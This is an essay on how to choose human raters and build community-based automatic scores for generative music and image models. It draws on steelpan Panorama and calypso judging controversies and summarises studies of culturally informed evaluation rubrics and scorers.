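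Teague competes in Panorama, so he has an interest in the answer, and an adventurous arrangement can lose for other reasons. Remy told When Steel Talks' *Steelband Panorama 2012* that as a judge she had always rewarded creativity. A better test would be to have some judges score recordings with the rubric and others without it, and see whether the unusual arrangements do better without it. The complaint is old. Paul (1996), in *Goddard Knocks Panorama Judges*, reported that the arranger Pelham Goddard was already calling the judging system archaic.

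Players have also adopted the rubric's vocabulary. When a captain of the band Phase II described its 2026 arrangement to TTT's *Panorama 2026*, she praised its motif development, melodic development and reharmonisation. She may have been thinking of the judges, or these may be the qualities she values in an arrangement. A developer who asked her to rate generated steelpan music would have trouble telling which.

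Panorama is also only one use of the steelpan. Remy recalls that in the 1960s bands played many tunes for Carnival, before DJs took over most of that work and the prize money made it more worthwhile to play one elaborate tune. A generator tuned on Panorama scores would learn to make contest pieces, so it might respond to a request for street party music with an eight-minute piece full of key changes.

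### The Road March and the "bush judges"

The Road March title goes to the song that Carnival bands play most often as they pass the judging points, so it is decided by counting plays rather than assessing quality. In 2026 Machel Montano won it for a record twelfth time with "Encore". Bands played the song 171 times, against 127 for the runner-up and 97 for third place, according to TTT's *Machel Montano Makes History With 12th Road March Win* (2026).

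The Trinbago Unified Calypsonians' Organisation (TUCO), which runs the Road March contest, says the result rests "purely on statistics" (quoted in Trinidad Guardian, *TUCO fires Road March 2025 tabulator after media interview*, 2025). The count measures whether a song works for a crowd walking behind a truck, and nobody has to judge whether the chorus is witty or the trumpets are in tune. A slow, clever calypso about the budget therefore has almost no chance of winning.

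People can still influence a count. TUCO used to stop singers from performing their songs on truck after truck, but its president, Ainsley King, confirmed that they may now do so as often as they like. He denied a rumour that a new rule limited their appearances to prevent "padding" (Ramdeo, 2026). King sees the extra appearances as hard work, but they also mean that the total partly measures the singer's stamina and budget. Play counts on a music service have the same weakness, since promotion raises them.

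Trinidadians call Panorama's fans, who have plenty of opinions but no vote, "bush judges". Sokah2Soca's *Panorama 2025 Bush-Judges* says that almost none of them understands what it takes to judge a steelband arrangement. The same blog's report on the university panel sided with the bush judges and condemned official judges who bring their biases to the job. Few members of the public attended the panel, where someone suggested that Panorama should also score by rank.

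A Trinidad Guardian columnist observed in *Sports and Carnival judging concerns* (2026) that the steel band leading after the first round usually wins. He suspected that the judges were lazy or weren't rotated, but allowed that the bands might not improve between rounds. It may also be that the best band in January is often still the best in February. He also complained that the costumes in the King and Queen of Carnival contest had all started to look alike, and he blamed the judges because designers were giving them what they wanted. If he is right, people can narrow an art form by trying to please a panel, much as training a generator to score well on a reward model narrows its output.

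Fans and experts often judge different things. A fan may consider which band she enjoyed most, while a judge has to decide how well the arranger developed a motif.

### The political songs that missed the 2026 final

The argument over the 2026 Calypso Monarch, Trinidad and Tobago's national title, was more serious because it involved the government. Forty singers performed in the semi-final in February, and the judges sent 11 to the final to face the defending monarch, Helon Francis. Several singers with strong political songs missed out. One of them, the former monarch Roderick "Chuck" Gordon, complained about "discrepancies in the marking", Sookraj (2026) reported for the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian. Some fans suspected that TUCO had given in to the governing United National Congress.

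King denied it. He said the judges were independent, specially trained and selected by a committee. He also pointed out that Francis had won in 2025 with a political song, according to the Trinidad Guardian. That win is weak evidence, because the present government came to power only after Carnival 2025, and the critics' complaint was that judges had accepted such songs under the previous government.

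The result of the final doesn't settle the matter either. Karene Asche, who got through the semi-final, came fifth with a political song, so the judges did not exclude all such songs. Francis came sixth with a thinly veiled attack on the government, but he had a place in the final as defending monarch. Terri Lyons won with 263 points, and the next seven singers all scored between 235 and 245, according to Achong (2026). With those seven so close, slightly harsher marking of political lyrics could have changed several places without anyone noticing.

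Gordon and another singer, Addelon "Banjela" Braveboy, published their score sheets. Two sheets chosen by disappointed competitors can't show how the judges treated everyone else, and the calypso historian Zeno Obi called for the release of all the scores. The opposition leader, Pennelope Beckles, had an obvious political reason to accuse the judges, but said that doing so without seeing the criteria and marks would be unfair. Full score sheets would show whether political songs lost marks on lyrics or on something else, but not whether a low mark for lyrics came from bias or from a weak verse.

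Hollis "Chalkdust" Liverpool, who has won the title more often than anyone else, blamed incompetence. He told the Guardian that nobody could learn the nuances of calypso in two days of training, and that many of the performances weren't true calypsos. Years earlier he had offered to train the judges himself, but the organisers said this would be biased.

The organisers' worry was reasonable, since a competitor who trains the judges can teach them to prefer songs like his own. But in a small tradition, most people with deep knowledge have competed, taught a competitor or grown up with one. Lyons, for example, is the daughter of the soca star Super Blue. Excluding everyone with such a connection would leave mainly people who know less about calypso. One compromise would be to let several veterans with different tastes train the judges together, and to publish what they teach.

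After Carnival, King promised to review the judging. The row is also a warning for developers who plan to hire calypsonians as raters. Raters who depend on an organisation that needs government money or goodwill may hesitate to reward an attack on a minister. The developer would see only a low score and might conclude that the verse was bad.

### What carries over to rating a generative model?

Much of the Barbados mark sheet would work for a generated song. A rater with a recording and the words can judge melody, lyrics and arrangement, which together carry 70 of the 100 marks. Stagecraft and presentation carry 15 and don't apply to an audio file. The other 15 are for vocal delivery. A rater can hear whether a synthetic voice is clear and expressive, but the criteria also include a personal approach rather than an imitation, and a generator's voice may not belong to anyone.

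Dropping the live criteria raises the weight of lyrics from 35% to half, because only 70 of the original 100 marks carry over easily. Calypsonians may approve, since many of them care most about the words. But the developer should still ask them to set new weights, because the foundation chose the old ones for singers on a stage.

The mark sheet also gives no marks for being a calypso. It hardly needs to, because every competitor belongs to a calypso tent (a company of singers that puts on shows during the season) and organisers expect a calypso. A generator has no such background, so it could produce a catchy pop song about palm trees, with neat rhymes and words that fit the beat, that scores well on every line of the sheet. Raters would first have to decide whether the song is a calypso at all, and judging by Chalkdust's complaint, experienced people will disagree about some songs.

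Panorama judges give marks for clean playing partly because it is difficult to get a hundred people to play a fast run together. A generator can produce the run without rehearsal, so a precision score would be a poor measure of whether its music is good. The marks for arrangement would be more useful, although raters would need to hear a whole piece because a motif can't develop much in a 20-second clip.

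Some of what a live audience responds to isn't in the recording. Lyons began her winning song, "Blessings", on her knees in prayer and ended it waving the national flag before a cheering crowd, some of them in tears. Spectators had objected loudly to the rankings until the announcer called her name last. A rater who hears the same melody through headphones, as one of fifty clips that afternoon, judges much less of the performance.

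Topical songs also carry a risk for the singer. In Barbados, the foundation checks finalists' lyrics before the show and sends back any that it considers defamatory. A singer who performs them anyway may face disqualification, the foundation's legal costs and a ban from its competitions of up to five years. When a calypsonian attacks a minister, the audience may admire her nerve as well as the verse. A generator can produce the same verse for anyone who types a request. Raters can tell the developer whether that verse is sharp, but even a highly rated verse shows no courage, because the generator can't be punished for it.

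The singer also has to answer for the song. Everyone in the audience knows who she is, and the Barbados rules hold her responsible even for what her dancers do on stage. The foundation must also announce the judges' names before each stage of the contest. Music developers could name their raters too, but this would expose them to the abuse that Panorama judges already get. In the Trinidad Guardian's satirical column *Pan's so-so results*, fans accuse the judges of trading points for free T-shirts in a cemetery at night. Raters who agreed to be named would need some assurance that the company had followed their scores.

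## Who should be chosen to rate a model's output?

Suppose a developer has a model that arranges soca tunes into eight-minute pieces for steel orchestra, and wants people to judge which of two arrangements is better. Arrangers and experienced players know the most about this, but they also have the most to lose if the model arranges well.

### Seven groups who could rate a steelpan arrangement

No one appears to have compared these groups as raters of generated pan music. The table is based on what each group's members do and how they earn money.

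| Group | What they know | What they could gain or lose | Whom they leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangers | How to develop a tune across a whole band | Rating fees now, commissions later | Players, listeners, arrangers without a well-known band |
| Players | Whether a band could learn and perform the piece | Rating fees; paid performances that recordings could replace | Listeners and people who have stopped playing |
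| Trained adjudicators | The Panorama criteria and how to compare bands | Their reputation and future judging work | Styles that score badly at Panorama |
| Home audience | What people in Trinidad and Tobago recognise and enjoy | Little money; some pride in how the music sounds abroad | Pannists, whom other listeners outnumber |
| Diaspora | Pan as bands play it in London, New York or Toronto | Local bookings; a tie to home | Players who never left |
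| Paid crowdworkers | General sound quality, seldom steelpan | A fee that often rewards speed | Almost everyone in the tradition |
| Officials of a national body | The bands, the rules and the politics | Funding, influence and good relations with sponsors | Critics of the body and bands outside it |

Because of her conflict of interest, an arranger might mark down every generated piece for fear of losing commissions, or favour pieces that resemble her own work. The developer can check for bias by mixing in unperformed arrangements by human arrangers without telling her which are which. If she is equally harsh on the human and generated pieces, she has high standards and the developer should keep her as a rater.

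Steelpan players notice faults that other listeners may miss. A three-note chord on a single tenor pan, the high-pitched drum that usually carries the melody, can sound fine in a recording, but a player has only two sticks and can't strike all three notes at once. This matters a great deal to a bandleader who wants music to perform, but hardly at all to someone who wants background music for a video.

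Trained adjudicators would be the quickest to recruit, since Pan Trinbago already knows who they are, but they would bring the preferences they apply at Panorama. Audiences at home and abroad can both say what they enjoy, though the developer should record their answers separately. Someone who left Port of Spain in 1985 may prefer the pan music of that time, but she may also rehearse with a Brooklyn band every week and know more about pan than most of her relatives in Trinidad.

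Crowdworkers can catch clicks, distortion and recordings that stop halfway, which saves the arrangers' time. Officials would be more useful for finding raters than for rating the music themselves. They know which bands a panel has overlooked, but when rating they have to consider what the government, the sponsors and the member bands will think.

For this task, the developer should ask arrangers and players about the arrangement and ask the audience a different question, such as which version they would rather hear again.

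### Does the choice of group change the result?

The most detailed evidence concerns harmful pictures. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) built a data set called DIVE from 637 people's answers to 1,000 pictures and their prompts. They recruited similar numbers from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. To imitate a small panel, they randomly drew five answers from one group and five from everyone else, and repeated this 100 times. Of the 450 pictures in the "bias" category, Black, Latino and South Asian raters consistently flagged 24 to 28 that the others passed, so changing the panel changed about 6% of the verdicts.

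Raters trained to apply a safety policy had assessed the same pictures earlier and missed many of the bias cases that the larger pool recognised. This might concern anyone who relies on raters trained in a rubric, though the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary pictures, because Rastogi and colleagues deliberately picked ones that had split the earlier raters. They also had no demographic details for the policy raters, so they couldn't tell whether training or background explained the difference.

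The gap between Black and White raters also depended on the wording of the question. When raters were asked how harmful they personally found a picture, Black raters gave a higher score than White raters with a probability of 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When they were asked how harmful other people would find it, the probability fell to 0.53. Pannists might likewise agree more about what Trinidadians would call good pan music than about what they like themselves.

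DIVE measures harm, and it groups people by demographics rather than by what they know. It makes it more plausible that adjudicators and a panyard crowd would disagree about some arrangements, but it can't show how many.

In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) collected 10,911 ratings of pictures of weddings, greetings and other customs in ten countries. Each rater was born in the country whose pictures they rated, held its nationality and spent most of their childhood there. All still lived there except some of the raters for China. These insiders often disagreed with each other, with agreement between 0.28 and 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study had no outside raters, so it doesn't show whether insiders rate differently from outsiders.

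Some indirect evidence about outsiders comes from HPSv2, an automatic score trained on general human preferences. It matched these raters' overall scores poorly, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that its training data had too narrow a range of raters and prompts. They also found that a picture's overall score followed its fit with the prompt more closely than its visual quality, whereas quality often dominated in an earlier study where people compared pictures side by side. Asking pannists what is wrong with each arrangement before asking for a score might therefore shift their attention from sound quality to the music itself.

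Studies of AI music mostly compare people with more and less musical experience. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which listeners rated music before and after learning where it came from. Listeners in general gave the AI pieces lower ratings, and experts were more critical of them than non-experts. This may be because experts hear more faults or because they object more to AI.

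In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), musical experience didn't help people tell AI music from human music. Listeners who strongly opposed AI in music still preferred the AI-generated music 66.7% of the time. Both results are good reasons to hide the source from raters. They are weaker evidence of whether pannists would be fooled, because a trained violinist may not know how a steel band should sound.

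### Eight national groups judge pictures of home

Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, set out to build a benchmark, a standard test for comparing image generators. They compiled a list of cultural elements from 27 earlier studies and took it to three online workshops with 34 people, 29 of whom described themselves as experts. The participants added hairstyles, tribal marks and people's gait to the list. Kiden and colleagues dropped the benchmark after several participants, particularly those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a "universal test". Whether a picture is right depends on what someone wants it for and on how well the assessor knows the culture.

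A steelpan checklist would have the same weakness. A generated piece could have the right drums, a key change and a big ending and still sound wrong to someone who has spent time in a panyard. Workshop participants said generated pictures were "kind of off" but could not explain why. A developer should also let pannists say that a piece sounds off without having to explain why.

The participants also feared that companies would extract a community's knowledge and leave the community no control over what happened next. Ratings make this easy, because a pannist who explains why a bass line is wrong has told the company how to fix it. Some participants wanted developers to hire cultural experts for their evaluation teams, which would give the experts a salary but also let the company dismiss them.

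In the last part of the study, members of the research team and 16 outside evaluators formed eight national groups, including Irish, Mexican, Swiss and Ugandan ones. They wrote down what they expected to see, rated pictures that Google's Gemini had made of their own country, and then discussed them. There were 312 pictures, 39 per country.

The evaluators found stereotypes in nearly three-quarters of the pictures and called about half of those demeaning. The Ugandan group flagged 60% of its pictures as demeaning and the Nigerian group only 3%. The Swiss group thought all of its pictures were stereotyped but none were demeaning, since they matched the image Switzerland promotes to tourists.

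With about three people in each group, replacing one person could change these figures a lot. The two men in the Nigerian group saw nothing demeaning in a portrait that the only woman found both demeaning and unsatisfactory. She was also the only one of the three still living in Nigeria. Among the Irish evaluators, those living abroad reacted more strongly than residents to repeated pictures of people drinking Guinness, because the pictures reminded them of slights they had experienced. The diaspora was therefore more lenient than residents in the Nigerian group but harsher in the Irish group, so a developer can't correct for where evaluators live with a simple rule.

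Nationality was also too broad a category for some details. One Swiss picture showed Bavarian lederhosen. The group's only Swiss German gave it the lowest score for coherence, while the two French-speaking Swiss gave it 4 and 5 out of 5. "First Nations" and "Trinidadian" would similarly be too broad for choosing raters of formline and pan, respectively.

Raters agreed with one another far more in the Pakistani (0.53) and Irish (0.42) groups, each made up of women of about the same age, than in the mixed South Korean (0.01) and Nigerian (−0.06) groups. A developer that keeps only the raters who agree with one another may therefore end up with people who are alike, whether or not their ratings are right.

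These were small groups of acquaintances and volunteers judging breakfasts and birthdays, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to pan or calypso. The disagreements are more useful because they show what a group can miss when it lacks one kind of person.

### Who passes as an insider?

*LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) recruited two raters for each of five countries. Raters had to speak the local language natively, know the culture well and have lived in the country for at least ten years, and both their parents had to be natives living there. For steelpan, these criteria would exclude a lifelong Trinidadian pannist whose mother came from Grenada, and admit someone who knows the country's food and festivals but has never entered a panyard.

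*Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of what language models know about communities that live on both sides of a border, at first accepted raters who either belonged to the community or had training in ethnology. The researchers began to require both after finding that members often didn't know the particular cross-border facts they had to check. For pan, several years in a band would probably be more useful than a degree.

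Some requirements for raters have little to do with the art. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) required participants to be at least somewhat familiar with language models. That makes sense for judging a chatbot's values, but it could exclude a seventy-year-old arranger who hears every wrong note but has never used a language model.

A developer could instead test what candidates know, for instance by playing them two real arrangements and asking which has a deliberate mistake in it. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* used a similar check, in which raters had to answer four of five hidden questions correctly. Whoever writes the answers then decides who may rate. If the developer writes them, the raters are again applying the developer's judgement, which Coyne calls extension. Arrangers should therefore write the answers.

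### How many raters are enough?

Consulting one respected delegate is cheap and quick, and she can explain her decisions. But the developer has nobody to compare her with, so it can't separate her taste from her community's standard. A panel nominated by the bands has a mandate and can include different kinds of expertise. A random sample is the best guide to what pannists as a whole think, if someone has a complete list of them.

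Random samples need to be fairly large. Suppose ten randomly chosen pannists hear an arrangement and eight approve of it. Wilson's formula gives a range for the share of all pannists who would approve:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share who approved (0.8), n is the number of raters (10), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.717 ± 0.227, or roughly 49% to 94%, so the developer can't be sure that most pannists would approve. If 80 out of 100 had approved, the interval would be 71% to 87%. If the original ten rated fifty arrangements each, the 500 ratings would give the developer a good picture of their taste, but the sample would still be ten pannists.

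Now suppose the ten are carvers in a tradition with only thirty living masters. The usual formula is for samples from a much larger population. Drawing ten from thirty multiplies the standard error by √(20/29), or 0.83, which narrows the interval only slightly, to about 54–93%.

The small sample matters less here mainly for other reasons. Eight of the thirty masters have approved, and the developer can ask the other twenty. Once sixteen have approved, they are a majority, whatever the rest think. If the masters have appointed the ten to decide for them, the vote is a decision rather than an estimate of what all thirty think, so it needs no confidence interval.

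None of this helps if the developer picked the ten because they reply to email. The developer then can't use the interval to conclude anything reliable about the other twenty, who may have stayed away because they dislike the project.

### Rating alone, talking it over and answering "neither"

Having raters work alone prevents copying, but it also prevents them from learning from one another. The French-speaking Swiss might have changed their scores if the Swiss German had told them about the lederhosen. If raters in a panyard discussed their scores, though, a nineteen-year-old might be reluctant to contradict an arranger who has won Panorama.

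*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) suggests the Delphi technique as one way to gather a community's wishes without a meeting. People answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons, and answer again. With pannists, the developer should keep both rounds of answers. Someone may change her score because she has learned from the summary that a part is impossible to play, but if everyone simply moves towards the majority, the second round may be less useful than the first.

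Raters also need the option not to choose. "Neither of these is good pan music" is a judgement, while "I can't tell" means the developer should ask someone else. DIVE had an "unsure" option for people who lacked the cultural background to judge a picture.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that raters often answer without having a real preference, and that developers should distinguish this from disagreement. Suppose 100 people must choose between two arrangements. Sixty have an opinion and prefer A by 45 to 15, while the other forty click at random. The developer sees about 65 votes to 35 and concludes that people are fairly divided, although those with an opinion prefer A by three to one. If raters can also answer "neither", the developer could use those votes separately to train a filter that rejects bad arrangements before anyone ranks them.

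When raters judge something like whether a new rhythm belongs in pan music, the developer should keep each person's answer with some details about that person. Averaging the Nigerian group's answers would have hidden the woman's objection. Kiden and colleagues recommend publishing raters' backgrounds for this reason. In a small tradition, however, those details can reveal who the raters are. For example, Tobago may have only one female arranger over sixty.

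### Pay, workload and credit

Listening to a pair of eight-minute arrangements takes 16 minutes, so a pannist would need more than 13 hours to judge 50 pairs. Judging as many pairs as TuneJury used, about 21,800, would take roughly 5,800 hours. Playing two-minute extracts would cut that time by three-quarters, but raters would miss how the arrangement develops.

Pay varies widely. Nayak and colleagues paid $10 to $15 an hour, and Rastogi and colleagues paid $22.50 for a session that averaged 37 minutes, or about $36 an hour. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* paid each country's minimum wage, while the raters in *Knowing Is Not Telling* were volunteers.

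At $15 an hour, the steelpan ratings would cost about $87,000, and each pannist would earn $200. At the DIVE rate, the total would be about $212,000, and each pannist would earn $487. Either total is small for a company that trains large models, and either payment is small for an arranger who might lose a commission because of the resulting model. It would be fairer to pay arrangers what they charge for professional advice than to pay them crowdwork rates.

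Some pannists would like to be credited in the release notes, while others would worry that their neighbours will take a credit as an endorsement. The developer should ask each of them whether they want to be named, and let them change their minds after hearing the finished generator.

### When does rating count as taking part?

A pannist who has spent 13 hours choosing between A and B has worked for the company, but she may not have had a say in what it makes. Some of the people interviewed for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) counted contributing data as participation. The paper notes that this definition could include almost everyone who uses the internet, so it is nearly useless for deciding whether pannists have influenced a generator.

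*Democratic Perspectives and Corporate Captures of Crowdsourced Evaluations* criticises companies for describing crowdsourced ratings as democratic. The voting format suits the company and leaves little room for deliberation or dissent, and people give up their time, labour and data to vote. This criticism is fair when raters see a page with two buttons, but it applies less well to a panel that can reject the question.

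*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) offers a more practical test. Rating can count as participation if someone documents the contribution and can link it to a change in the AI system or the rules around it. So the company should be able to show pannists which ratings it used and what changed as a result. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) looks at the decisions around rating that raters usually don't control, such as who defines the labels, chooses the material, resolves disagreements and decides on later uses.

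By either standard, pannists take part if they choose the tunes, rewrite bad questions and help decide what the company may do with their answers. Not all of them will want to attend the meetings. *Reimagining Data Work* proposes letting people choose how involved to be. A pannist who only wants to rate ten arrangements and collect her fee should be free to do that, but the company shouldn't count her as a partner.

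### What if the spokespeople are an elite?

A developer looking for steelpan experts will probably start with arrangers who have won Panorama, give interviews and know someone at the university. They have earned their reputations, but they also benefit from the current idea of good pan music. If they supply the ratings, the generator may learn to make pieces like theirs, and the developer may present those pieces to the world as authentic steelpan. The developer's fees and contacts would go to the same few people. A young arranger with an unsponsored band would have to compete with both the famous arrangers and a generator trained on their taste.

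Leaving out the experts would not solve this, because somebody still has to choose the raters. If the bands don't choose them, the company's staff will, and the staff are an even smaller group who don't answer to any pannist.

Rotating the panel's members reduces the risk. About 70 bands were entering Panorama in the mid-2010s, so if each has its own arranger, a panel of ten new arrangers each year would include all of them within seven years. The developer would also have to stop using old ratings, or the first panel's taste would continue to shape the generator after its members had left. In a place as small as Montserrat, a ban on serving twice could quickly leave no experienced calypsonians to serve, so it would be better to replace only part of the panel each time.

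Arrangers may also all share the same blind spot, which a mixed panel would help with. The bands could reserve places for players, people from small or unsponsored bands, and pannists abroad. They could fill some of these places by lottery, because famous arrangers might otherwise pick their own former students. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* also proposes that the company state openly when experts or intermediaries are speaking for other people. For example, the records would list a Panorama champion as a champion, not as "the steelpan community".

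Publishing panellists' disagreements makes it harder to treat one style as the only authentic one. If seven panellists approve an arrangement and three say that its harmonies are thirty years out of date, the company should report both opinions. It could also keep the two sets of ratings separate and let users ask for either style. Panellists who fear losing their next commission may want to dissent anonymously, although in a group of ten their colleagues will often guess who dissented.

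## Can a community's standard be turned into an automatic score?

A panel of pannists can judge a few hundred arrangements in a season, but a commercial generator can produce far more in a day. A developer will therefore want a model that predicts the panel's decisions. Two projects from 2026 built automatic scores with communities, one from written criteria and the other from one person's ratings. The scores were good enough to filter out many bad pictures but much worse at ranking the rest, and neither project covered music.

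### Defining a standard before measuring it

Social scientists separate defining a concept from building a tool to measure it. "Good steelpan music" is vague until pannists say what they mean by it, for example that a real band could play the piece and that the arranger develops the tune. The developer can then build a tool, such as a set of questions for an AI model, and apply it to new pieces. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, by Johnson and colleagues, calls these steps systematising, operationalising and applying.

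The split lets people who know the art debate the definition without learning machine learning. It also makes failures easier to trace. If the score favours dull arrangements, the pannists may have left something out of their definition, which should be addressed in workshops, or the model may be unable to detect what they asked for, which requires more engineering.

### Yes/no rubrics for a drum and a boat

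Johnson and colleagues held online workshops with 10 blind or low-vision people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each community discussed two objects, including the mridangam (a two-headed drum used in South Indian classical music) for Tamil Nadu and the chundan vallam (a long racing boat) for Kerala. Participants looked at a set of pictures, most of them generated, and said whether each could be shown to the public as an example of the object. Facilitators read descriptions aloud to the blind participants, who could bring a sighted partner. Everyone then listed what a good picture must include.

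The researchers turned the features people agreed on into yes/no criteria, between five and ten for each object. The nine criteria for the mridangam include a black circle in the middle of each drumhead, leather straps running along the body, no intricate patterns on the wood, and the drum lying on its side. Participants cared whether the object was recognisable and whether it would work. Without the straps, for instance, nobody could tune the drum.

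To test the rubrics, the researchers generated 50 new pictures of each object, ten from each of five models, and the team member who had run the workshops checked them. A picture counted as appropriate only if it met every criterion. About 10% of the mridangam pictures passed, and none of the chundan vallam pictures did.

All five of the successful drums came from GPT Image-1, the newest model in the test, which got half of its ten pictures right. Its usual mistake was to decorate the body, while the other models' drums lacked the black circles altogether. The boats failed mainly on the stern. Only one of the 50 had the right kind, although 31 were suitably long and narrow. A developer can use these details to fix particular faults, which a single score for "quality" would not allow. The pass rates are probably out of date, since image generators have improved since 2025.

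A rubric that requires every criterion also gets stricter as criteria are added. If a model met each of nine criteria 90% of the time, independently, only 39% of its drums would pass. Requiring every criterion is reasonable for an object with essential parts, but it would be a bad way to judge calypso, where a brilliant lyric can make up for a plain arrangement.

Participants disagreed about 33% of the workshop pictures. The figure ranged from 13% for the boat to 63% for pallanguzhi, a board game from Tamil Nadu. Johnson and colleagues left the most contested features out of the rubrics. For example, blind participants disagreed about whether a guide cane should have red tape, which often signals that the user is deafblind, so the rubric accepts canes with or without it.

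In a living tradition, the features people disagree about will often be the new ones. A soca rubric limited to agreed features would not cover a rhythm that half the producers dislike. That is better than banning the rhythm, but it means the score can't be used to tell an adventurous song from a safe one. Agreed criteria can also go out of date. If a respected drum maker started carving patterns into mridangams, pictures of the new drums would fail until somebody revised the rubric.

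When the researchers applied the rubrics to the workshop pictures, the results matched the participants' majority verdict more than 80% of the time. They acknowledge that this is a generous test, because the rubrics came from discussions of those same pictures.

A developer could ask a language model for a rubric instead of holding workshops, but the rubric may be wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a rubric for the kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, that was close to the community's. However, its mridangam rubric omitted the black circles, and its rubric for a braille notetaker required a screen "for visual feedback", which blind users can't see. Newer models would probably do better, but a rubric can describe an object accurately and still miss how its users want it shown. Johnson and colleagues suggest giving communities a machine-written draft to correct,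 which would be quicker for calypsonians than writing a rubric from scratch.

### Can a model apply the rubric?

Johnson and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the 300 new pictures against the community rubrics. Its verdicts matched the researcher's on 78–88% of pictures, depending on the object. The last column of the table, calculated from the researcher's pass rates, shows how often a judge that rejected every picture would have matched the researcher.

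| Object | Passed by the researcher | Passed by GPT-4o | GPT-4o's match with the researcher | Match if a judge always said "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

A judge that rejected every picture would match or beat GPT-4o's agreement rate on five of the six objects. That judge would be useless because it would never find a good picture, so an agreement rate means little when nearly all the pictures are bad. GPT-4o also accepted too many pictures of every object except pallanguzhi, for which it recognised only 22% of the good ones.

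The judge, GPT-4o, did well on obvious features, such as whether a cane had white sections (98% agreement), and badly on shapes, materials and arrangements. It agreed with the researcher only 39% of the time on the mridangam's leather straps, finding proper straps in 88% of the pictures, while the researcher found them in 32%. Its prompt specified that the picture was supposed to show a mridangam, which may have biased it toward reporting straps. An automatic music judge could make the same kind of mistake if its prompt identifies a song as a calypso.

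People also had trouble applying the written criteria. A second team member, who had not spoken to the participants, agreed with the first only 64% of the time on guide canes, but 88–100% of the time on the other objects. One criterion said that a saree must not have "heavy embellishments". The second person rejected any embellishment, while the first, who was the facilitator, remembered that participants were happy with a decorated border, which the written criterion didn't mention. Sample pictures for borderline cases would help both human and machine judges, and a steelpan rubric would need sample recordings.

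### A scorer trained on one person's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) starts from examples instead of criteria. The researchers worked with three disability organisations, which serve people with visual impairments in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya, and people with dwarfism in the United States. Each had already assembled a library of 400 photographs showing how its members wanted to be seen. The organisations grouped the photographs under themes such as education and employment and wrote a detailed description of each.

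The researchers then built a Community Scorer for each organisation:

1. They took 100 descriptions from the library and gave each one to three image generators, which produced 300 pictures.
2. A designated lead from the organisation rated each picture from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).
3. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Phi-4-Multimodal, on 70% of the ratings and used the other 30% to choose the best version.
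4. They tested it on 90 to 120 new pictures, made from simpler prompts and rated by the same lead.

Fine-tuning took less than three and a half hours on a single graphics processor, so most of the time required is the community's. The lead for visually impaired Kenyans spent three months consulting more than 50 people before rating anything. This consultation gives the lead's opinion more weight than a single delegate's usually has, but that opinion is still one person's interpretation of what the others said.

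In early trials, the leads struggled to choose between a picture that infantilised a disabled person and one that left out the disability, because both were equally bad. The pairwise choices behind most reward models can't record that two pictures are equally bad, so the leads rated each picture from 1 to 5 instead. They also couldn't consistently separate how a person was represented from how well the picture was made, so they gave one overall score.

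*A Survey on Evaluation Metrics for Music Generation* (2025) recommends the opposite for music, which is to break quality into smaller, clearly defined dimensions. Separate scores would give a developer more information, but only if raters can score each dimension reliably. Calypso judges have practice with mark sheets and might find this easier than the leads did. Both methods are worth trying with the same people.

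The choice of scoring method can change a picture's result. The Kenyan lead would give a high rating to a respectful scene of a blind student using a braille device in a mixed classroom, even if the device had errors. Under the British workshops' rubric, a notetaker with invalid braille fails. Neither standard is wrong, because two different communities set them for different kinds of picture. A similar choice arises in music. A wonderful arrangement with one impossible chord would fail a checklist, but an arranger giving an overall rating might forgive the chord.

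### How closely did the scores follow the leads' ratings?

The researchers measured this with Kendall's τ (tau), which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of items. With no ties, the formula is:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Suppose a pannist ranks four arrangements W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and a model ranks them W, Y, X, Z. Of the six pairs, the rankings agree on five and disagree only about X and Y, so τ is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite rankings, and random scores would average 0.

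| Automatic score | Visually impaired people, Kenya | People of short stature, Kenya | People with dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| HPSv2 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| CAIRE | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LLaVAScore | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 without fine-tuning | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

CLIPScore, a standard measure, converts the picture and the written request into lists of numbers and checks how similar the lists are, so it can give a high score to a demeaning picture of a blind student as long as the picture contains one. HPSv2 predicts what people in general like. CAIRE did poorly even though it is meant to measure cultural relevance. LLaVAScore, which uses a multimodal model to rate how well the picture fits the request, did best overall among the existing measures.

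Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.50 means that the Community Scorer ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the lead, and a τ of 0.22 means 61%. For CLIPScore the figure was between 51% and 57%, and chance would give 50%. The Community Scorers are clearly better than CLIPScore on these figures, but the one for visually impaired Kenyans still ordered about two in five pairs differently from the lead.

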